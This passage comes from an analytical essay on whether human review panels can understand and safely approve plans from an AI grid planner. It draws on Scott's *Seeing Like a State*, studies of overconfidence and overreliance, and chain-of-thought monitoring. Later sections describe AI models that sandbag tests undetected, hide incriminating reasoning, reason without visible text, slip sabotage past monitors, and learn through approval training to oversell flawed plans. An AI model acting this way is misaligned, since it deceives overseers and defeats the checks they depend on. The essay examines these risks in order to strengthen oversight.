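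The first crop of spruce grew in soil that the old forest had enriched over centuries. Foresters had cleared the undergrowth so lumberjacks could move about more easily, which left fewer insects, birds and mammals. They had also removed the rotting wood that returned nutrients to the soil. Pests that fed on spruce now found it everywhere, and a storm could flatten a whole stand of equally tall trees. The losses became obvious only with the second crop. Scott quotes the forester Richard Plochmann, who estimated that production fell by 20 to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters then tried to replace what they had removed. They raised ant colonies, which schoolchildren looked after, and put up nesting boxes for birds that had lived in hollow trees.

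Plochmann's figure compares later spruce crops with the first, so it doesn't show that the mixed forest would have produced more timber. Many of the old woods were also in poor condition, because peasants had grazed animals in them and raked up the leaves for bedding. Scott says Germans used *Waldsterben*, or forest death, for the worst cases, but the word became common only in the 1980s, when people feared air pollution was killing the trees.

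The case is still a warning against relying on trials alone, because a forester who tested the method for 80 years would have called it a success. The foresters' understanding of the plan did not help either. They could explain every step, but they did not know how the soil stayed fertile.

### Moving Tanzania's farmers into villages

In the 1960s most Tanzanian farmers lived scattered across the countryside, near their fields. President Julius Nyerere wanted them to live in villages, where the government could provide schools, hospitals, clean water and eventually electricity. At first moving was voluntary, and few people went. According to KAWA's *Ujamaa Policy*, a teaching text, Nyerere announced on 6 November 1973 that living in villages was an order.

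Over the next three years, the government forced at least five million people to move, by Scott's estimate. African Arguments' *Tanzania* (2020) reports that officials burned homes and entire villages to make people leave, and cites estimates that 80–90% of the rural population moved, which would be roughly eleven million people. Some of the difference may come from different ways of counting who moved. *Villagisation and the 1974–6 Economic Crisis in Tanzania* (Briggs, 1979) notes that officials created some villages in the Rufiji delta by drawing boundaries around people who stayed where they were.

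Officials often chose sites beside all-weather roads, which made the villages easy to reach and to tax. But according to Scott, as summarized in DeLong's review, the soil there was often poor or unsuited to the crops farmers knew. Farmers lived far from their fields and could not protect them from pests. Crowding people and animals together encouraged cholera and livestock epidemics. Herders who had to bring their cattle to a single place ruined the pasture around it. Scott thought the damage would have been worse if the state had been stronger and farmers had not run away, smuggled goods and worked as slowly as they could.

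The political scientist Mahmood Mamdani, cited in African Arguments, calls the economic result catastrophic. Tanzania exported 540,000 tons of surplus maize in 1970 and imported 300,000 tons in 1974. But the order came in November 1973, so the comparison begins more than three years before most of the forced moves. There was also a drought in 1974, which KAWA blames for the crisis, along with higher oil prices and a world recession. The moves probably reduced harvests, for the reasons Scott gives, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

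Leander Schneider's *Government of Development* (2014) disputes Scott's account of the Tanzanian case. Scott nevertheless ranked the book above every other study of villagisation, in a comment that AbeBooks reproduces. In another comment there, the historian James Brennan writes that its archival evidence reveals the policy's "peculiar, personalized, and self-destructive aspects". If he is right, the disaster may have had less to do with a wish for a legible countryside than with one man's power and the local officials who tried to please him.

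### Metis and the conditions for disaster

Scott calls the knowledge that planners ignored *metis*, a Greek word for the kind of practical cunning Odysseus had. It is close to tacit knowledge, like that of the control-room operator who knows a line should stay out of service but can't say why. Scott contrasts it with *techne*, which people can write down as general rules and principles.

One of his examples comes from New England, where Squanto, a Native American, is said to have told European settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were as big as a squirrel's ear. An official could more easily enforce a date from an almanac, but that date would be wrong in a cold spring or on a colder hillside. Squanto's rule would still work there because the oak leaves would grow later too. People can put some metis into words, as Squanto did, but they would find it harder to write down everything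 an experienced farmer notices when the rule is about to fail.

Ignoring metis doesn't always lead to disaster. Scott thought the worst cases combined four conditions:

1. The state simplifies nature and society so that it can administer them.
2. Its leaders believe in what Scott calls high modernism, an overconfident faith that science entitles them to redesign how people live.
3. The state is authoritarian enough to force the design on people.
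4. The public is too weak to resist.

Every modern state meets the first condition, and many democratic governments have had leaders who met the second. The last two conditions determine whether anyone can stop a bad design. The comprehension requirement lets the panel stop the planner, but the people who live with the grid may have no way to overrule the panel.

### What readable records made possible

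Scott did not think legibility was always harmful. He points out that American health officials identified Legionnaires' disease and AIDS as new diseases through regular reports from a network of hospitals. He also describes a 1941 map by the Amsterdam city statistics office, on which each dot stood for ten Jewish residents. The map helped the Nazis deport them. Both the reports and the map made a population more legible, and their effects depended on who used them.

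Health workers eradicated smallpox by finding each outbreak, listing the people who had been near the patient, and vaccinating them. They could not have done this without making the population legible. Relief workers likewise need to know how many people are hungry and where they are. A land title lets a farmer prove to a court or a bank in another city that a field is hers, though it may also erase a neighbour's customary right to graze animals there after the harvest. Even in Tanzania, many resettled farmers received officially recorded plots.

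Scott shows that readable plans can fail badly and explains how, but he collected failures, so his cases don't show how often such plans fail. Alexander (2017), in *Book Review*, thinks the selection is unfair to high modernism and offers sanitation and the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests with new crop varieties, as successes. DeLong asks why Scott began with German forests instead of English farms, where systematic experiments had led to crop rotations that kept the soil productive.

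### Scott and Hayek

DeLong's main complaint is that Scott repeats the economist Friedrich Hayek without admitting it. From the 1930s, Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. For example, a mill owner knows that one of his machines is wearing out, but the planning office does not. Prices let other people adjust to what he knows without him explaining it. DeLong thinks Scott avoided Hayek for fear of seeming to support unrestrained markets.

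Others also place the book in an older liberal tradition. Timothy B. Lee's *Of Hayek and Rubber Tomatoes* (Cato Unbound, 2010) places it squarely in Hayek's. Levy (2010), in *Letters to the Editor*, goes back to Adam Smith, who criticised rulers for trying to flatten society so that nobody could obstruct their policies.

Scott said he differed from Hayek because markets also standardise things and destroy local knowledge. DeLong calls this "at best undemonstrated". He accepts that mechanical picking led to tasteless "rubber tomatoes", but points out that people bought them because they were cheap. He also sees metis everywhere in large companies, from the way a cashier flicks a barcode past the scanner to what pilots learn in simulators. Scott himself allows that people were glad to lose some skills, such as lighting fires with flint. Farrell (2007), in *DeLong, Scott and Hayek*, replies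 that Scott's book does give reasons for disagreeing with Hayek, some of them compelling, though Scott should have developed them.

The dispute affects the comprehension requirement because Hayek's argument is about where knowledge is held, however intelligent the planner. If only one line worker had seen that a flood had shifted a buried cable, an AI planner far more intelligent than any official still wouldn't know. The panel might find out by asking the line worker, which is a reason to include people with local experience.

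But Hayek also gives opponents of the requirement an argument. People successfully rely on a system that gets food into a large city's shops each morning, though nobody understands all of it. The shops would be empty if an official had to understand every delivery before it left. The comparison with the planner's grid programme is limited, because thousands of people arrange those deliveries separately and any shopkeeper can refuse a bad offer, whereas a single planner wrote the programme and households can't refuse the parts they dislike.

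### Simple plans and local detail

Some writers have applied Scott's ideas to computing. *Seeing Like a Data Structure* (2024) describes how people increasingly see the world through the abstractions computers use to store information. *High Modernism made our world* compares failed state plans to Facebook's ambition to connect everyone through algorithms. Neither is about people approving an AI system's plans, so the lessons for the comprehension requirement are inferences from Scott's cases, not claims he made.

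The most worrying inference is that reviewers will favour crude plans. In Scott's account, the French official Victor Legrand routed the first railway from Paris to Strasbourg straight east across a plateau, far from the towns along the River Marne. Anyone could understand the straight route, but the railway was ruinously expensive because it missed many of the people and goods it was meant to carry.

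A panel has a similar incentive to favor uniform plans. If the planner proposes one relay setting for all 400 substations, the panel might need half an hour to understand it. If it proposes 400 different settings, each taking half an hour to understand, the panel needs 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. Scott says that for city planners, too, every exception to a uniform design takes time and money. The panel might choose the single setting even if it worked badly at a hundred of the substations.

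But a plan can be simple without being uniform. The planner could propose one method for calculating each substation's setting from the age of its relays and the generators nearby. The panel would study the method once and check a sample of the results, and each substation would still get its own setting. Squanto's advice works the same way, since one rule about oak leaves gives a different planting date in each valley. The panel would lose only the local detail that no such method captures, and nobody has measured how much of a plan's value usually depends on that detail.

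What counts as understanding a plan also matters. Legrand's line was easy to read, but a reviewer who had to trace its effects would have asked how many passengers lived near it. Nyerere's officials could explain why they wanted villages, but could not correctly predict what would happen to crops several miles from the nearest house. Both plans would pass a rule that required only readable steps, but they should fail one that also required reviewers to trace the effects, provided the reviewers knew enough about the places to notice what was missing.

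### Who could refuse

Scott's cases can also be read as support for the comprehension requirement. Nyerere's government was a planner that thought it knew better than the farmers. If the AI planner corresponds to the government, the panel corresponds to the farmers, who had no veto. If the farmers could have rejected the villages until someone could answer their objections about soil and pests, most of them would probably have stayed near their fields.

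Nyerere answered such objections by saying that the state might have to make farmers grow a crop "until they realize that this brings them a more secure living". People could defend an opaque plan in much the same way, by saying that reviewers should approve it now because they will see its benefits later. This argument is reasonable for a trial that people can leave, but Nyerere applied it to millions of people whose old homes his officials had burned.

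The analogy is imperfect because the farmers objected based on knowledge of their land that the government lacked, not because they failed to understand the plan. Their case supports giving a veto to people who know the local conditions and will live with the results, which is a different rule from requiring officials to understand the plan. Officials may like a readable plan because it gives them control. Scott observes that Soviet collective farms were bad at growing food but good at letting the state take the grain. A panel that answers only to the government could approve a programme that it fully understands and that serves the government at everyone else's expense.

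### Refusing a plan and remaking the world

The German foresters cut down forests, and the Tanzanian officials moved people, to make what they managed easier to understand. A panel that rejects the relay measure because it can't understand it leaves the grid as it is, so it destroys nothing that worked. The country still loses whatever the measure would have added, which could be a great deal if the existing grid is failing.

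A panel that refuses opaque plans can still approve one that destroys benefits it can't see. Suppose it rejects the planner's programme because the grid includes thousands of small generators, each run differently by its own owner, and is too complicated to follow. The planner then proposes to close them all and build five identical power stations. The panel can now follow every step and the reasons for it. But some of those generators kept hospitals running during storms, and others heated nearby homes, and neither use appears in the panel's accounts. If the new programme brings 8 billion dollars of benefits that the panel can see and destroys 9 billion dollars of benefits that it can't, the country ends up a billion dollars worse off than if it had done nothing.

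A panel that overlooks the hospitals may choose a plan that is worse than doing nothing and believe it has gained 8 billion dollars. The definition of capability cost does not account for this mistake, because it assumes that the panel picks the best plan it understands, which can't be worse than doing nothing.

A planner could learn to make such proposals without intending any harm if its developers rewarded it for approval. A simpler grid is easier to explain, and plans that are easier to explain win approval more often. The panel could protect itself by requiring a separate justification for every simplification. For each thing the plan would remove or make uniform, the planner would have to say who uses it now and what they would use instead, and the panel would check the answer with those people.

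Some simplifications would be acceptable. For example, replacing the dozen old relays with the same model as the rest would make the grid easier to understand and probably safer, and few people would miss the old ones.

Scott advised planners to take small steps, prefer changes they can undo, expect surprises, and leave room for people to improve on the plan. The panel could follow this advice by closing a few of the small generators first, keeping them in working order through one winter, and asking the hospitals what happened.

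## Whether reviewers understand the plans they approve

The comprehension requirement protects people only if someone can tell whether the reviewers understand a plan. Asking them is unreliable because people tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this tendency the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation, rating their understanding again along the way.

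Participants' ratings of their own understanding had fallen by about a point on average by the time they had tried the question. They were much better at judging their knowledge of facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta, so the illusion is more than general overconfidence. A power grid, with its many hidden causes and effects, is the kind of system people think they understand better than they do. An engineer who has read the planner's paragraph about rotors but written no explanation herself is like a participant giving the first rating.

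The psychologist Rebecca Lawson tested people's knowledge of bicycles instead of asking them to rate it. NPR Illinois (2015) reports that more than a quarter of participants in one study, and 43% in another, failed to pick the drawing with the chain in the right place. One wrong drawing showed the chain looped around both wheels, which would make steering impossible. People who knew more about bicycles did better but still made mistakes.

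The wording of the question may explain part of the drop in Rozenblit and Keil's study. In *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) gave 83 students a similar task but told some of them to rate their understanding of an object's physical workings. Among those students, the drop disappeared for a manual air pump and shrank for a zip. The other students may have based their first ratings on how well they understood what a zip does. The panel should therefore ask the engineer whether she understands why the relays must trip after 0.3 seconds. If asked whether she understands "the measure", she could say yes and mean only that she could carry it out.

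A lower rating also doesn't show that someone has found the gap in her understanding. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had 240 people rate how well they understood six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. Their ratings fell even for the devices they had not explained. The effect persisted in two further experiments with a control group that only copied out a text. Trying to explain something seems to make people more modest about their understanding in general. That is useful, but an engineer may still not know which part of the relay measure she has misunderstood.

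Most of this research is about ordinary people and household objects. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) notes recent views that scientists may not be so different from ordinary people, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues for taking that possibility seriously. Neither shows how badly a protection engineer would misjudge her understanding of relays. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may mistake what they can easily look up for what they know, so AI might make the problem worse. This is another reason to test the engineer without her AI assistant.

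### Five ways to test a reviewer

The table compares five tests of whether the engineer understands the relay measure, using the accounts of understanding from Hills and Dellsén.

| Test | What the engineer does | What it measures | How she could pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Rates her understanding from 1 to 7 | Only the feeling of understanding | She is confident |
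| Explaining back | Says in her own words why the relays must be faster | One of Hills's abilities | She rewords the planner's paragraph |
| Predicting a change | Says what would happen if the coal plant stayed open until year six | Hills's ability to handle similar cases, and part of Dellsén's model of what depends on what | She has learned a rule of thumb, such as "fewer rotors, faster relays" |
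| Finding planted flaws | Looks for errors that examiners have put into the plan | How accurate and complete her model is, in Dellsén's sense | She notices numbers or wording that look out of place |
| Rebuilding a missing step | Works out what a measure that examiners have removed must have done | Hills's ability to draw a conclusion from reasons, and Dellsén's model | She remembers what such plans usually contain |

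Some surgeons ask patients to explain an operation back to them before they sign a consent form. A patient might say that the surgeon will remove her gallbladder through small cuts and that there is some risk of bleeding. This shows that she knows what she is agreeing to, but not that she could tell a good operation from a bad one. She doesn't need to, because the surgeon has trained for years and other doctors can check the work. Explaining a plan back is too weak a test for the panel's members, because they have to do that checking themselves.

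Predictions are harder to fake if the examiners write the questions after hearing the engineer's explanation. If she has learned that fewer rotors mean faster relays, they could ask about a grid that loses a rotor but gains batteries that respond within milliseconds. Her rule would then give the wrong answer or no answer.

Rebuilding a missing step is probably the hardest of the five to pass by imitation, but someone who understands the plan can still fail it. The engineer might keep the grid stable by adding a heavy unpowered rotor instead of changing the relays. Her answer might be just as good as the planner's, so the examiners would have to judge whether it works rather than whether it matches. A reviewer may also understand a clever measure without being able to invent it.

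As with the heart drugs, the engineer could pass all five tests with a false explanation if her examiners believed it too.

### When people check an explanation

The planner's explanations could still help reviewers catch its mistakes, but only if reviewers check the explanations. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) studied when people bother to do so. In five experiments, a total of 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured *overreliance*, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

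Some people saw only the AI's suggestion, and others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path crossed a wall. Highlighting had no clear effect on overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50, where finding the exit unaided takes far more work than following a coloured line. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help even in the large mazes, because they took too much work to check. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

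In the most obvious version, the path changed colour after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, and each judged about three wrong answers. Even if those 45 judgements were independent, the true rate of overreliance could be as high as about 7%.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. This is encouraging for the comprehension requirement because it suggests that better explanations and better pay would make reviewers more careful. However, in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than doing the task itself. The simulated AI's explanations also always revealed its mistakes, such as a path drawn through a wall, whereas a planner trying to mislead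 the panel would hide them.

### Explanations of answers that people cannot check

The panel's position is more like that of the participants in a study by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited people who had finished high school and showed them AI answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could follow the explanations but could not solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, of which four were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

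| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

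Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers, right or wrong, and that only two-sided ones help people tell the difference. The full reasoning made people accept more of the correct answers and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. People who read it told right answers from wrong ones as well as those who saw both sides. People who saw two-sided explanations did accept the smallest share of wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about seven points, as large as their advantage over people who saw no explanation.

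In every group, people still accepted about half of the wrong answers. A panel that did no better would be nearly useless as a safeguard.

The participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. So they trusted answers much more when they felt they understood the reasoning, but their judgement was, if anything, slightly worse. The comparison is imperfect because participants decided for themselves which explanations were helpful, and the unhelpful ones more often came with wrong answers. But a panel that approved plans whenever its members felt they understood them would be relying on the same feeling.

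### Formats that people like

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of laying out an AI's reasoning. They used GPT-5 to solve problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge, and kept only those it solved correctly in all six formats. They then put a single error, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise, into some of the solutions. Fifty people recruited through university classes looked for the errors.

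People found the faulty step 95.5% of the time when GPT-5 had reasoned step by step, but only 57.1% of the time when it had first written a plan and then carried it out. The planned format still got the most votes when people chose their favorite, with 13 to the step-by-step format's 11. A two-vote margin is too small to show that people prefer the worse format. But since they performed so differently on the two, the close vote suggests that they can't easily tell which format helps them.

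Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so every percentage is based on fewer than 50 judgements. Lim and colleagues also warn that the results may depend on the type of error and where it appears. The panel should still choose the planner's explanation format by testing which one helps its engineers find errors, instead of asking which they like.

### Eighteen flaws out of twenty

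Suppose the examiners put 20 flaws into a grid plan and the engineer finds 18. Her score is 90%, but 20 flaws are only a small sample of those she might have faced. To find the range of true detection rates, *p*, that are reasonably compatible with her score, statisticians can solve

|0.9 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 20)

The square root is the standard error if the true rate is *p*, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its mean. The solution ranges from about 0.70 to 0.97, so the engineer may miss between 3% and 30% of flaws like these.

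That range matters when a plan contains several flaws. If there are five and she finds each one independently, her chance of finding all five is 0.97⁵, or 86%, at the top of the range and 0.70⁵, or 17%, at the bottom. A longer test would narrow the range. To be 95% confident that she finds at least 95% of such flaws, the examiners would need her to find every flaw in a test of about 60.

They also have to count false alarms, since a reviewer who objected to every measure would find all 20 flaws. In Lim and colleagues' study, people found more than 90% of the errors both in the plain format and in one that split each problem into smaller ones. But they wrongly saw errors in 8% of the sound solutions in the plain format and 21% in the split format.

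More seriously, the planted flaws may be easier to find than the planner's own. Examiners can plant only flaws they can think of, and they usually change one thing and leave the rest of the plan alone, so the flaw contradicts something nearby. If they change a relay setting from 0.3 seconds to 3, the engineer can notice that it doesn't fit the paragraph about rotors. A planner could hide a dangerous setting by making the whole plan consistent with it, or spread the danger over two measures that are harmless on their own. Reviewers who know about the planted flaws may also search harder than usual.

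Suppose one plan in 50 has a serious hidden flaw and the engineer approves every plan in which she finds nothing wrong. If she catches between 70% and 97% of these flaws, between about one in 160 and one in 1,600 of the plans she approves will be flawed. But she could get the same score on the planted flaws and catch only 10% of the planner's own flaws. About one in 55 of the plans she approves would then be flawed, so her review would hardly have reduced the risk.

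A separate AI system could write flaws that are harder to catch if its developers rewarded it for getting them past reviewers, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their sneaky prover. These flaws would make a better test than flaws written by people, though the planner might still be better at hiding flaws than the system that wrote the test. If the planner makes only honest mistakes, the test might be harder than reviewing its real plans. A high score is therefore fairly good evidence that the engineer can catch honest mistakes, but much weaker evidence that she can catch deliberate flaws.

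### Who sets the test

Examiners can sometimes plant a flaw without knowing what the best plan is. They don't need to know the ideal relay setting to know that a relay with no power supply won't trip. But if nobody understands a measure, examiners can't be sure that changing it makes the plan worse. If they changed a relay setting at one substation from 0.3 seconds to 0.4, they might have planted a flaw, made no difference, or improved the plan. They could rely on the planner to determine which, but the test would then show only whether reviewers agree with the planner.

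The company can check some of the engineer's answers against what later happens on the grid. Before the company changes the relays at 20 substations, she could write down how often she expects each relay to trip over the next six months, and why. Nobody has to know the right answer in advance, and the planner can't influence the check unless it also controls the meters. Like any trial, this works only for effects that appear soon and do little harm.

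The examiners could also use old plans with known results. They could give the engineer the documents that a grid company had before a major blackout, with the names removed, and ask her what would go wrong. They would have to choose obscure cases, because she may have studied the famous ones. The flaws in these plans got past real experts, so they are not artificially easy. But people wrote the plans, so a good score would not show that she could find the flaws in a plan no person could have written.

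These methods all fail when no person knows the answer to a question about the plan, no trusted simulator can calculate it and no safe trial can reveal it. Nobody can then establish that a reviewer understands the plan. A cautious panel would treat such a plan as one it doesn't understand, however fluently its members explain it.

Whoever sets the test should also have nothing to gain from approval. A company that sells the planner may be tempted to write easy questions, and so may a government that has promised a new grid by the next election.

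### Measuring fatigue and pressure

An engineer who understands the relay measure on Monday morning may approve the next one on Friday evening without reading it. Airport security has a similar problem, because staff watch X-ray screens for hours and almost never see a weapon. Some airports add images of weapons to scans of real bags and record whether the staff notice. The panel could similarly plant flaws in the plans it ordinarily reviews, provided that somebody keeps a clean copy and removes every flaw before anyone carries out the plan.

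To measure fatigue, the examiners could randomly place half of the flaws in the first hour of the day's work and half in the last, and compare how many the reviewers find in each. They would need about 200 flaws in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share found from 90% to 80%. If five reviewers each received ten planted flaws a week, this would take eight weeks. Reading time is quicker to measure but less informative. A reviewer who approves a 40-page plan in three minutes can't have read it, but one who takes three hours may have been doing something else.

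Approval given under pressure is harder to tell apart from honest agreement. The panel could have each member record a private verdict before the discussion, then compare those verdicts with the public vote. If four of the five members privately doubted a measure that all five then approved, they may have learned something from the discussion, or they may have given in to pressure. Asking each of the four to write down what changed her mind would help distinguish the two. The examiners could also compare how many planted flaws reviewers report when a deadline is close and when it is months away.

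Outsiders could check whether reviewers who raise more objections are less likely to have their contracts renewed, even when their objections prove correct. If so, other reviewers will soon notice and may object less. Paying reviewers for each genuine flaw they find would encourage closer checking, as the larger bonus did in the maze study, but the panel would have to deduct pay for false alarms so that reviewers couldn't profit by objecting to everything.

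## Whether planners can be held to the restriction

Suppose the engineers pass every test and do understand why a grid without the coal plant needs faster relays. They still don't know whether the planner proposed faster relays for that reason, because they have seen the text it wrote but not the computation that produced it.

### A plan is also an output

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Steven Byrnes explains why he initially distrusted the idea of supervising an AI system's process. The AI prints its next step, people read the printout, and the AI carries out the step. Nobody sees the thinking that produces each printout, even though people seem to be watching the process, so Byrnes found the name "process-based" to be "almost a shell game". Reading the printouts doesn't ensure that they describe everything that matters.

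Even a true explanation can leave out why the planner preferred one measure to another. Suppose 50 sites would suit a new control centre equally well. The planner recommends one and correctly explains that it has good roads, two power supplies and no risk of flooding. The panel can check all of this, but it can't tell whether the planner picked that site because the computers there would be the easiest to break into. The panel could ask for a list of every site that meets the standard and pick one at random. That would take the choice away from the planner, as long as the planner hadn't left good sites off the list.

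Byrnes later decided that he had misread the version he was criticising, by Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk. Like MONA, Karnofsky's version never trains the AI on the consequences of its steps, so it doesn't depend on people seeing the AI's thinking. Byrnes agrees that this would stop training from gradually rewarding small, unnoticed grabs for power. But he still expects such an AI to develop preferences about the future, because forecasting the future helps it predict what auditors will say. Those preferences could go unnoticed as long as they led the AI to choose steps the auditors favoured.

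### Two out of three

One critic of process supervision argued that developers can achieve any two of these goals but not all three: performance better than any human's, a record that faithfully shows how the system reached its answer, and a record that people can read.

Computers have worked out the result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, hundreds of trillions of positions in all, by calculating backwards from the end of the game. A program using the resulting tables can play these endings perfectly, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves. A faithful record of why a move wins would be the calculation itself, which nobody could read. A teacher might say that the move brings the rook into play, but that isn't why the table contains it, and the same advice would fail in many similar positions.

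The panel would face a different problem depending on which goal it gave up. If the planner is better than people and keeps a faithful record, the panel may be unable to read it. If the record is faithful and readable, the planner may be no better than the engineers, though it could still be useful for its speed. If the planner is better than people and its record is readable, the record may be a simplified story written afterwards, which is also a risk with translator models. The panel could check that story against the physics of the grid, but it would learn little about why the planner chose the plan.

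Developers don't always have to choose between performance and readability, because a planner can outperform people by being faster and more thorough, without using ideas they can't follow. Suppose it reads the maintenance records of all 400 substations in an hour, finds the dozen with slow relays, and notes the page where it found each one. An engineer couldn't do that in an hour, but she can check any entry. The strength of the chess tables, by contrast, comes from a huge number of cases that no short explanation covers. Most plans are probably somewhere in between, so developers can gain some readability by giving up some performance.

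Reviewers can also judge whether a plan will work even if they have no faithful record of how the planner found it. They need that record only to find out whether the planner deliberately left something out.

### Training on the panel's verdicts

Byrnes thinks training on audits will teach an AI to propose steps that look better than they are, even if it starts out with no wish to deceive. He expects its explanations to become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever auditors can't check them.

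Suppose 10% of a planner's plans have a hidden flaw. Reviewers approve 80% of the flawed plans but only 60% of the sound ones, because the sound plans are more open about their difficulties. If each round of training makes each kind of plan more common in proportion to how often reviewers approve it, the ratio of flawed to sound plans after *n* rounds is

(10 / 90) × (80 / 60)ⁿ

After eight rounds, about 53% of the plans are flawed. If reviewers had approved 50% of the flawed plans instead of 80%, the share would have fallen to about 2.5%. So training on the panel's verdicts could make the planner much safer or much more dangerous, depending on whether reviewers approve flawed plans at a lower or higher rate than sound ones.

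Byrnes is inclined to accept Karnofsky's view that overselling its proposals does not by itself make an AI likely to escape human control. But an oversold plan could still cause a citywide blackout.

### Penalising bad reasoning

Many AI models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, and developers can have another model read it for signs of bad intent. If developers also penalise those signs during training, the penalty makes the model honest only if it never learns to cheat without writing about it. Suppose a model gets 10 points for cheating on a task and 6 for doing it honestly, and loses 5 if it writes about cheating. A model that cheats openly gets 5, which is less than it would get for honesty, but a model that cheats silently gets 10.

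OpenAI's research in 2025 found that rewarding a model for well-behaved reasoning can lead it to omit incriminating thoughts while it continues to misbehave. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes this risk, and OpenAI therefore has a policy against directly grading chains of thought when it trains reasoning models. The policy doesn't guarantee complete reasoning, since the model in MONA's loan experiment seems to have been reluctant to mention nationality even before the penalties began.

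In the same year, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from several AI companies and institutes, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They say that reading chains of thought shows promise as a method of oversight, although, like every other known method, it misses some misbehaviour. They warn that the ability to monitor chains of thought may be fragile, and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

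### GPT-6 Astra

The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and some of its sabotage got past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside unrelated text.

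Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports how often three OpenAI models changed their reasoning as testers asked, when the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The rate was 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

These tests mostly measure what Astra can do when told to, rather than what it usually does. OpenAI also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour roughly half as often as Sol. That probably reflects some real improvement, but the number of flags also depends on how much misbehaviour the monitors catch. If they caught 80% of Sol's violations and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags even if both models committed the same number of violations.

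Some of Astra's reasoning never becomes text. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) describes a method called recurrent depth, which OpenAI used in part of the model. An ordinary reasoning model passes its input through all its layers, writes some text, and feeds that text back in to take the next step. A model with recurrent depth also sends its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything, and those passes produce no text. This can save a great deal of computing power.

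OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that they had limited the method so that Astra's reasoning stays legible. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki also co-authored the 2025 paper on monitorability. Pachocki thinks monitoring could become harder, but for reasons that don't depend on such changes in architecture.

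*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a later study by his company, OpenAI, partly supports him. It looked at how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they do write. Some changes in architecture improved reasoning without text, but so did using a base model that was better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

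AISI reached a similar conclusion in December 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports one of the measurements. Without writing any working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. A planner that can do this much work without writing anything could leave a lot out of its record.

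AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when asked, but struggle to do so when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. That is somewhat reassuring for the panel, since a plan with 100 connected measures would probably take a lot of reasoning. Chains of thought are also still useful after something goes wrong. Kahn reports that Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, thinks reading them was one of the only ways investigators could work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

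### Whether a weaker model can follow the reasoning

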